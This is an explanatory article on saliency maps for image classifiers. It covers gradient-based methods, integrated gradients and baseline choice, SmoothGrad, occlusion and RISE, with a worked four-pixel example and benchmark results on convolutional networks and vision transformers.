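# Pixel-level and segment-level saliency maps: how attribution maps for images are built, coloured and read

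## What a saliency map is and the two ways of making one

A saliency map is an image-sized array of numbers that records how much each part of a picture mattered to an image classifier's output. Software usually displays the numbers as colours laid over the picture. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that scores a picture against a fixed list of classes such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The network computes those scores with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why it classified a particular photograph as a greyhound. A saliency map partly explains the score by showing where in the photograph it came from.

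Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed some of the first saliency maps for deep networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Many other methods have followed. The maps are also called "sensitivity maps" and "pixel attribution maps", among other names listed in *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. In medicine, for example, a pathologist who receives a tumour score from a model needs to know which regions of the tissue slide produced it (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*).

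### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Classifiers often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, the reference size Danese and colleagues use. An image of that size has 50,176 pixels and therefore 150,528 numbers, all of which the classifier takes as input.

For each class the function produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

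$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to one.

The difference between a logit and a probability matters for saliency maps because a class's probability depends on the logits of every class. For example, a toy classifier with three classes might give a photo the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, which softmax turns into roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. If changing one spot in the photo lowers the dog logit to −1 and leaves the other two alone, the cat probability rises to about 94%, although the cat logit has not changed. The spot's original content was lowering the cat probability, so a map of the cat probability would mark it as evidence against "cat", while a map of the cat logit would leave it blank.

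Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images that maximise the score of a class. They used raw scores, or logits, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. Danese and colleagues also explain the logit, as do Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) in *Grad-CAM*. Others, including Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) in *RISE*, explain the probability. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader should know which one a given map explains.

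*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines an explanation of a prediction as text or a picture that helps a person understand how the parts of one input relate to the model's output for that input. A saliency map therefore covers a single image. It also covers a single class, the target class, and a different target class gives a different map. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photo of two birds to which a standard network gives 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". (These add up to more than 100%, so the network evidently scores each class separately and does not use softmax.) Their map for "person" mostly highlights the left-hand bird. In their photo of a flock of sheep, the map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

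People usually make a saliency map for the highest-scoring class, which may well be wrong. In an example from Molnar's chapter, a network labelled an image of an octopus "eel" with 70% probability, so the maps explain the "eel" prediction.

### The map as a matrix

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) defines a saliency map as a matrix $S$ with the same dimensions as the image. The entry $s_{ij}$ is the saliency value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The number a method assigns to a pixel or region is also called an attribution. A colour pixel has three values but gets only one attribution, so a method that scores each value has to combine the three scores. Simonyan and colleagues kept the score with the largest absolute value.

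Bodria and colleagues describe the usual colouring, in which red marks pixels that contributed positively to the classification and blue marks those that contributed negatively. A map that distinguishes positive from negative values is called a signed map. Bodria and colleagues also say that a greater value of $s_{ij}$ means a more salient pixel, but this does not fit signed maps well, because the sign shows only the direction of a pixel's effect and the distance from zero shows its strength. A pixel at −3, for example, affected the score more than a pixel at +2.

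The same survey describes two ways of making a map. One assigns a value to every pixel. The other first divides the image into groups of pixels, called segments or superpixels, and assigns one value to each group. A division of the whole image into segments that do not overlap is called a partition. Segments usually group neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a reduction from thousands of pixels to a few hundred superpixels. Segments can also be squares. On images of ordinary size, Danese and colleagues use a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which leaves 256 values to estimate. Both methods fill the same matrix $S$, but in a segment-level map all the pixels of a segment have the same value.

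Using segments instead of pixels makes a map easier to understand and, for many methods, faster to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds or thousands of weights, even if every weight is open to inspection. Many methods also work by hiding part of the image and running the classifier again. Hiding each pixel of a 224-by-224-pixel image in turn takes 50,176 runs, while hiding each of a few hundred segments takes a few hundred. However, a segment-level map can show nothing smaller than a segment, and it depends on where the segment boundaries fall. Pratesi and Guidotti, in a handbook entry also titled *Saliency Maps*, call that dependence strict.

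Molnar's chapter sorts methods into gradient-based ones, which use the rates at which the network's score changes as the pixels change, and perturbation-based ones, which hide parts of the image. Either kind can produce a value per pixel or a value per segment. For example, XRAI builds its segment values from gradients, while RISE hides regions at random and produces a value for every pixel.

### An older meaning of the word

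Vision scientists were making saliency maps, in a different sense, well before anyone made them for deep classifiers. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*, built a system modelled on the early primate visual system. It combined image features at several scales into one map, then attended to locations in order of decreasing saliency. In this tradition, the map encodes how conspicuous each place in a scene is (Itti and Koch, 2001, *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*) and doesn't depend on a target class.

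Researchers still work on predicting where people look. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, treat the task as predicting where people's eyes come to rest, and they note that models in this field output "saliency maps" for historical reasons. One well-known model, DeepGaze IIE, learned from recorded eye movements, according to *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026). These maps are easy to confuse with attribution maps because DeepGaze IIE builds on networks first trained to classify images, and researchers in both fields draw their results as heat maps.

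A predicted gaze map can be checked against records of where people looked, and the datasets Agrawal and colleagues use have between 10 and 200 viewers per image. No such record exists for a classifier's saliency map, and Molnar calls this missing ground truth the big issue with all of these methods. From here on, "saliency map" means the map of a classifier's score.

### A four-pixel example

Since real networks come without an answer key, it helps to have a classifier small enough to check by hand. Take an image of four grey pixels in a row, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The image to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the logit of the target class is

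$$f = 4x_1x_2 + 2x_3 - 3x_4$$

For this image $f = 4 + 2 - 3 = 3$. To divide that 3 among the pixels, we have to decide what a missing pixel means. The stand-in for missing content is called the baseline. Here it is a black image, (0, 0, 0, 0), for which $f = 0$. A map therefore has to account for the rise in score from 0 to 3 between the baseline and the image.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input, relative to a baseline input. They argue that people also use a baseline when they blame something on a cause, because they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. They choose a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the missing parts, and Danese and colleagues replace each pixel with the average of its surrounding block,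 which removes the detail but keeps the rough layout of the scene.

The choice of baseline affects the attributions. Bodria and colleagues warn that a black baseline can make a method assign too little importance to an image's black pixels, since they barely differ from the baseline. In an extreme case, the four-pixel image would be identical to a white baseline, (1, 1, 1, 1), leaving nothing to attribute.

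With black as the baseline, the role of each pixel is plain from the formula:

- Pixels 1 and 2 count only together. They add 4 when both are white, and nothing if either is black.
- Pixel 3 supports the class. It adds 2 whatever the others do.
- Pixel 4 opposes the class. It takes away 3.

A signed map should be red at pixel 3 and blue at pixel 4. Pixels 1 and 2 are harder to colour because the 4 points belong to the pair, and the formula doesn't determine how to split them. Much of the disagreement between methods is about cases like this.

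A perturbation is a change to the input, usually one that hides part of it, made to see how the score responds. Turning pixel 4 black raises $f$ from 3 to 6, so pixel 4 was lowering the score. We could also treat the row as two segments, one with pixels 1 and 2 and the other with pixels 3 and 4. The map would then have the form $(a, a, b, b)$, with two values to find instead of four.

### Faithfulness, and two tests for it

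A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier's output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. A faithful map for that classifier marks the grass, and a neat outline of the cow would be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local faithfulness, which means the explanation has to match the model's behaviour for inputs close to the one being explained but may fail elsewhere.

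Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests, now common, that measure a map's faithfulness without asking people whether it looks right. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, highest-ranked first, and tracks how fast the probability of the class falls. A steep fall is evidence that the map is faithful. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a steep rise is evidence of faithfulness.

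### The main methods side by side

The plain gradient map measures how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the score. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the image. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid inside the network. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, while RISE hides many random regions at once. LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on altered copies of one image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all orders in which the parts could be added. XRAI sums integrated gradients over segments.

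The column for true resolution is there because the display can mislead. Software enlarges a coarse map until it covers the image, and the smoothing makes it look detailed. On one widely used network, a Grad-CAM map holds 14 by 14 values, so 196 numbers stand behind all 50,176 pixels. Bodria and colleagues even count Grad-CAM among the segmentation-based methods when they discuss their benchmark, although it cuts no segments. (Their overview of methods also lists RISE as tied to particular models. That looks like a slip, since their own text calls it model-agnostic and RISE needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.)

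| Method | Unit scored | Access to the model | True resolution | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | Gradients | Single pixel | Not as first published; the raw gradient is |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Gradients | Single pixel | Depends on the maps it averages |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel | Gradients | Single pixel | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a late layer | Activations and gradients | Layer grid, e.g. 14 × 14 | No, negatives become zero |
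| Occlusion | Patch | Inputs and outputs | Patch size | Yes |
| RISE | Pixel, through random masks | Inputs and outputs | Roughly the cells of the small masks it enlarges | No |
| LIME | Segment | Inputs and outputs | Segment | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Segment, for images | Inputs and outputs | Segment | Yes |
| XRAI | Segment | Gradients | Segment | Mostly read as a ranking |

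## Scoring every pixel with gradients

For an image classifier, a gradient is a list of slopes, one per input value. Each slope is the rate at which the target class's score would change if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Training a network also uses gradients, so the training software can already compute these slopes. It does so by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to the input, one layer at a time. A single backward pass gives the slopes for every value in the image. The methods in this section all start from these slopes, but they differ in which images they measure them on and what they multiply them by.

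### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues began with an easy case. If a class score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network computes something far more complicated, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

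The weights $w$ are the gradient at $I_0$, and the map shows their absolute values. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The highest values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

In the four-pixel example, the gradient of $f$ is $(4x_2, 4x_1, 2, -3)$, which equals (4, 4, 2, −3) at the image (1, 1, 1, 1). Pixel 1 has a slope of 4 only because pixel 2 is white.

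Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to find objects in photographs, expecting the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background. Because a map may mark only an object's most distinctive part, they then used a colour-based segmentation program to fill in the rest. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike theirs, had trained on the locations of objects. The result suggests that the gradient carries information about where the object is, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

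### Gradient times input

The slope of an output with respect to an input is different from that input's contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next euro should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 euros to the final capital and the second contributes 100. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one.

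The simplest way to get from slopes to contributions is to multiply each slope by the input value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It takes no more computation than the plain gradient. For the four-pixel image, where every pixel is 1, the result is again (4, 4, 2, −3). Each value is correct on its own, since blackening only pixel 1 lowers the score by 4, as does blackening only pixel 2. But the values add up to 7 while the score is 3, because the 4 points that pixels 1 and 2 contribute together are counted twice.

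Maps of this kind usually look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of that sharpness comes from the photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an edge between black and white in the photo can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. They also note that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up, so if black is 0, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

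Which colour counts as zero depends on how the software encodes images. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, trained their network on zero-centred images, in which zero stands for the average colour. We could re-encode the four-pixel image so that white is 0 and black is −1, and adjust the formula to match. The score and the gradient would stay the same, but gradient times input would be zero everywhere. Kindermans and colleagues found this kind of change in real networks, in an experiment Molnar describes in *Saliency Maps*. They added a constant to every image and altered the first layer to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but some methods produced different maps.

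Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also aim for contributions, but their main method does not need slopes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backward layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes $R_k \, a_i w_{ik} / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ to each neuron $i$ that feeds it, where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. A neuron with relevance 3 and weighted inputs of 4 and −1 therefore passes back 4 and −1. The rule becomes unstable when the weighted inputs sum to nearly zero, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator. LRP often gives the same result as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the two are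 equal, apart from the effect of that constant, in networks built from piecewise-linear units, provided the denominators include the bias terms. The most common such unit is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### Integrated gradients

The plain gradient and gradient times input both use the slope at a single point, where the score may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. This is called saturation. A large network with strong evidence for "greyhound" may likewise barely respond to a small change in any one feature of the dog.

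Integrated gradients avoids the problem by measuring slopes all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to pixel $i$ along a straight line between the two images, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output.

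On the path from a black baseline to the four-pixel image, every pixel has the same brightness $\alpha$. The slope of pixel 1 is therefore $4\alpha$, which rises steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2. Pixel 2 has the same slope, and the slopes of pixels 3 and 4 stay constant. The result is (2, 2, 2, −3), which adds up to 3, the rise in score from the black image to the white one. The 4 points that pixels 1 and 2 contribute together are now counted once and split equally between them.

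That the attributions add up to the change in score is a general property called completeness. The short proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes $g(\alpha)$ for the score at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The score must be differentiable along the line, though Sundararajan and colleagues note that the isolated kinks in ordinary networks don't affect the result.

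Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced images, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to roughly the change in score, so if they don't, the sum needs more steps.

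Adding up to the right total doesn't guarantee a sensible map. A map that gives each of the four pixels 0.75 also adds up to 3. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a rule for linear classifiers that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction.

Completeness doesn't single out the straight line either. Suppose we brighten pixel 1 fully before changing pixel 2. Pixel 1 then has no effect while it changes, and pixel 2 gets all 4 points, giving (0, 4, 2, −3), which also sums to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. This fairness between pixels is a good argument for the straight line, but it doesn't show whether the network behaves sensibly on the images along the line, which for a black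 baseline are dimmed copies of the photo.

### What the baseline does to the map

The table shows integrated gradients for the same white image and three baselines.

| Baseline | Its score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| White (1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is complete and valid, but each compares the image with a different baseline. The baseline also affects the ranking. Pixel 3 ties with pixels 1 and 2 under the black baseline but ranks below them under the grey one.

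A black baseline can understate the importance of dark pixels because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is close to zero for them. For example, pixel 4 is black in the image (1, 1, 1, 0). The image's score is 6, which is 3 more than if pixel 4 were white, so the darkness of that pixel is strong evidence for the class. Integrated gradients nevertheless gives pixel 4 exactly 0 from a black baseline, compared with (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3 from a white one.

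Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, found the same thing in photographs with altered brightness or saturation, where a black baseline missed the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot. Other fixed baselines also have weaknesses. A blurred baseline did badly on blurred photos, and a noisy one gave erratic values to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

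Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. They warn that a low score alone is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photo can also bring a class's score down to zero. If that altered photo is the baseline, the map may show traces of the change.

### Newer baselines and paths

*FRInGe* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that different baselines reflect different ideas about what it means for a pixel to be missing. One response is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients does this with baselines sampled from a reference distribution, usually the data themselves.

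*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead draws its baselines from the line between a starting baseline and the image. If we draw them evenly between black and white in the four-pixel example, the attributions average about (1.33, 1.33, 1, −1.5). These sum to 2.17, which is the image's score of 3 minus the baselines' average score of 0.83, so they fall 0.83 short of the full rise in score from black to the image.

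Another response is to fit the baseline to the task. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) deals with tissue slides, which its classifier receives as patches already converted into lists of numbers. A baseline of all zeros may have an unintended meaning in that form, and a dataset average leans towards the more common class. The method therefore compares a tumour slide with patches from slides without tumours. This suits a pathologist who wants to know what sets the slide apart from healthy tissue. It is harder to apply to a classifier with a thousand classes, because a class such as "greyhound" has no single opposite.

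Choi and colleagues compute a new baseline for each image. They change the network's weights slightly so that it does worse on the image, then search for a nearby image that gets the same response from the original network as the photo gets from the altered one. They also measured how steadily the network's confidence rises from baseline to photo, where 1 means that it never falls. On two common networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, standard integrated gradients scored 0.69 and 0.28, while their method scored 0.97 and 0.95. The low scores are a problem for the standard method because its average includes slopes from stretches where confidence rises and falls again. The high scores are less surprising, because the search aims for a baseline with lower confidence. The search also resembles the way attackers build images that fool classifiers, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned about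 such baselines. Choi and colleagues reply that their baselines can visibly erase the features the network relies on.

Other researchers change the path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists paths that go through blurred versions of the image, avoid regions with steep gradients, or favour regions important to the decision. The choice of path determines which parts of the network's behaviour enter the explanation.

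*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path that introduces the coarse structure of an image before the fine detail. It compares this path with older ones on 500 photos using DiffID, a measure that combines the insertion and deletion tests and gives higher scores to better maps. With an all-zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 and the new path 0.345. With a blurred baseline, the scores were 0.304 and 0.314, so most of the new path's advantage disappears when ordinary integrated gradients has a better baseline. On this evidence, it might be better for someone who already uses integrated gradients to try a blurred baseline before a new path. However, insertion and deletion tests also need something to replace missing pixels, and may favour some baselines over others.

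### Why raw gradient maps look like noise

Plain gradient maps often look like scattered bright dots. Molnar's chapter shows two examples, for a bowl of soup and an octopus, and compares them to the afterimages people see after looking at the sun. The scatter is partly due to saturation, where an important feature has a gradient near zero, so less important pixels can stand out instead.

The other reason is that slopes can vary wildly between images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photo by a random amount too small to see and tracked the slopes for one pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the slopes changed a great deal. Training rewards correct answers but does nothing to keep the slopes steady. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that in plain networks the gradients look more like white noise as layers are added.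 Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, suffer much less from this.

A ripple added to the four-pixel example shows how little it takes. Let

$$f = 4x_1x_2 + 2x_3 - 3x_4 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_3)$$

The new term never changes the score by more than 0.01. But the slope of pixel 3, which used to be 2, is now $2 + 10\cos(1000\,x_3)$ and varies between −8 and 12. It is about 7.6 at $x_3 = 1$ and about −2.4 at $x_3 = 0.997$. These two brightness values differ by less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

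SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over images close to the original. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. SmoothGrad can also smooth integrated gradients, but each of the 50 copies then needs 20 to 300 steps.

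In the rippled example, the positive and negative swings cancel, so the average for pixel 3 settles near 2. With 50 copies and 10% noise, it is typically still off by about 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also removes the ripple almost entirely and gives pixel 3 about 2.01. On the original formula, which has no ripple, SmoothGrad changes nothing except for sampling error.

### Cleaner maps and truer maps

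Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients in a random sample of 200 images. But they acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to how a network decides, in which case the noisy map would be the faithful one. The slope of 7.6 in the rippled example is also correct, because it describes the effect of a very small change, while the smoothed value describes the effect of larger ones.

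*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) provides better evidence by comparing ordinary classifiers with robust ones, which are trained to ignore small changes designed to fool them. The plain gradients of the robust classifiers show clear outlines, such as the shape of a goblet, without smoothing. Some of the noise in an ordinary classifier's map therefore reflects a real difference between the two kinds of network, not just a defect of the method.

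Smoothing hides that difference. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,735 images and compared the results with the plain gradient maps of the robust version. As they raised the number of noisy copies to 800, the two sets of maps became up to about 1.4 times as similar on average, although the ordinary network had not changed. Someone who saw only the smoothed map could think the ordinary classifier was more like the robust one than it is.

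SmoothGrad also adds some noise to the map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) observes that the random changes push some pixels outside the range of valid values, where the network's slopes have little bearing on real images. In the four-pixel image every pixel is already at its maximum, so about half of the noisy values would be brighter than white.

### Gradients on vision transformers

Researchers designed these methods for convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combine information from different patches through a mechanism called attention. Attention computes from the image how much each patch should draw on each of the others.

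In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 photos. The table gives their results for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16. "Peak in box" is the share of photos in which the map's highest value fell inside a rectangle around the object. A random point would score about 0.61. "Instability" measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

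| Method | Peak in box, ResNet-50 | Peak in box, ViT-B/16 | Instability, ResNet-50 | Instability, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

On the transformer, all of these methods except SmoothGrad are barely better than chance at finding the object. A stricter measure, the share of the map's total that falls within the object's exact outline, drops from 0.44 to 0.30 for the plain gradient and from 0.46 to 0.40 for SmoothGrad. A random map scores 0.18. All four methods still scored around 0.9 for peak in box on MobileViT, a hybrid of the two designs. The networks also differ in size, so Nishankar and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to architecture. A map that misses the object can still be faithful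 if the classifier relies on the background.

The ranking of the methods also changes between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A method that did best on convolutional networks is therefore not a safe choice for a transformer.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the problem with gradient maps for transformers. A transformer layer multiplies its input $X$ by weights $L(X)$ that depend on that same input. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts, one that treats the weights as fixed and one that accounts for how they change with the input. The second part can be large and unstable. The division into patches also leaves a visible grid in the map. The DAVE method drops the second part and averages the first over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the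 image, which blurs out the grid.

On a standard transformer, the highest value in DAVE's map fell on the labelled object 60% of the time, compared with 40% for integrated gradients, 34% for SmoothGrad and 33% for gradient times input. Integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad here, but Nishankar and colleagues found the reverse on the same type of network, so the ranking depends on the test as well as the network.

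LRP needed new rules for transformers because its basic rule does not cover attention, where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. The AttnLRP extension gives each quantity half of the relevance. It scored 0.83 for peak in box on ViT-B/16 in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, close to SmoothGrad. However, it has no published rules for several newer kinds of attention. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that classic LRP cannot run on any of the modern networks tested, and proposes rules that preserve total relevance across more network designs. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that earlier versions of LRP did not trace relevance through the information transformers receive about each patch's position. The relevance that flows through this position information spreads over the whole object, while the earlier maps pick out a few patches.

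DAVE and AttnLRP handle products differently. In the four-pixel example, suppose a network computes $4x_1x_2$ by using pixel 1 to set the weight on pixel 2. AttnLRP's rule would split the 4 points evenly between the two pixels, as integrated gradients does from a black baseline. DAVE drops the change in the weights before it averages, which would give all 4 points to pixel 2 and none to pixel 1, although blackening either pixel lowers the class score by the same 4 points.

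## Scoring pixels by hiding parts of the image or enlarging a coarse map

Blackening one pixel at a time, rerunning the classifier and recording how far the score falls produces a saliency map without gradients. In the four-pixel example, this gives (4, 4, 2, −3), the same map as gradient times input. The values add up to 7 instead of 3 because both methods count the joint effect of pixels 1 and 2 twice.

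Hiding one pixel in a photograph usually changes the score very little, and testing every pixel takes tens of thousands of runs of the model. Practical methods therefore hide larger areas and spread the results over the pixels. Grad-CAM instead enlarges a small grid of values from inside the network. All of these methods give every pixel a value, although their real resolution is much coarser.

### Sliding-window occlusion

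Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier was recognising the object in a photo or just its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class changed to "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, covering the wheel had the largest effect, even though the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the text on the car. Strong activity inside a network can therefore be a poor guide to what the class score depends on.

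If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with window $p$ covered, the attribution of the window is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

A positive value means that the hidden content supported the class. When windows overlap, each pixel has several values, which must be combined. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), for example, moves a 5-by-5 window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average value of all the windows that contain it.

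The size of the window affects the map. Suppose we slide a window two pixels wide along the four-pixel image. At its three positions, the score falls by 4, 6 and −1. Averaging over the windows that contain each pixel gives (4, 5, 2.5, −1). Pixel 2 now ranks above pixel 1, although the formula treats them identically, because one of its windows also covers pixel 3. Pixel 4 goes from −3 to −1 because its only window also covers pixel 3. Large windows mix the effects of neighbouring parts in this way, but small ones may leave so much of an object visible that the score barely changes. Selvaraju and colleagues tried windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

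The number of model runs depends on the step between window positions. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-pixel window and a step of 8 pixels, which gives 21 positions in each direction on a 224-pixel image, or 441 runs.

Occlusion can also understate duplicate evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that occlusion measures what a patch adds when everything else is present. If a photo shows two dogs and either is enough for the class "dog", hiding one barely changes the class score, and the map may leave both nearly blank.

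### RISE

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many random parts of the image at once. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the average score over all masked images in which that pixel stays visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\lambda$ is a pixel, and $M$ is a random mask with 1 at each pixel it keeps and 0 at each pixel it blackens. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

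The four-pixel image has only 16 possible masks, so we can compute the averages exactly. If each pixel stays visible half the time, the mean score over all masks is 0.5.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score when visible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Average score when hidden | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

The RISE map is the first row. A pixel with no effect would get 0.5, the overall mean, rather than zero. On real images the score is a probability, so every pixel gets a positive value, including pixels that count against the class. The values can therefore be used to rank pixels, but their sign doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

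The last row matches integrated gradients with a black baseline and adds up to 3. The double counting has gone because half of the masks that keep pixel 1 hide pixel 2. (The sum comes out right only because no term in the formula multiplies more than two pixels.)

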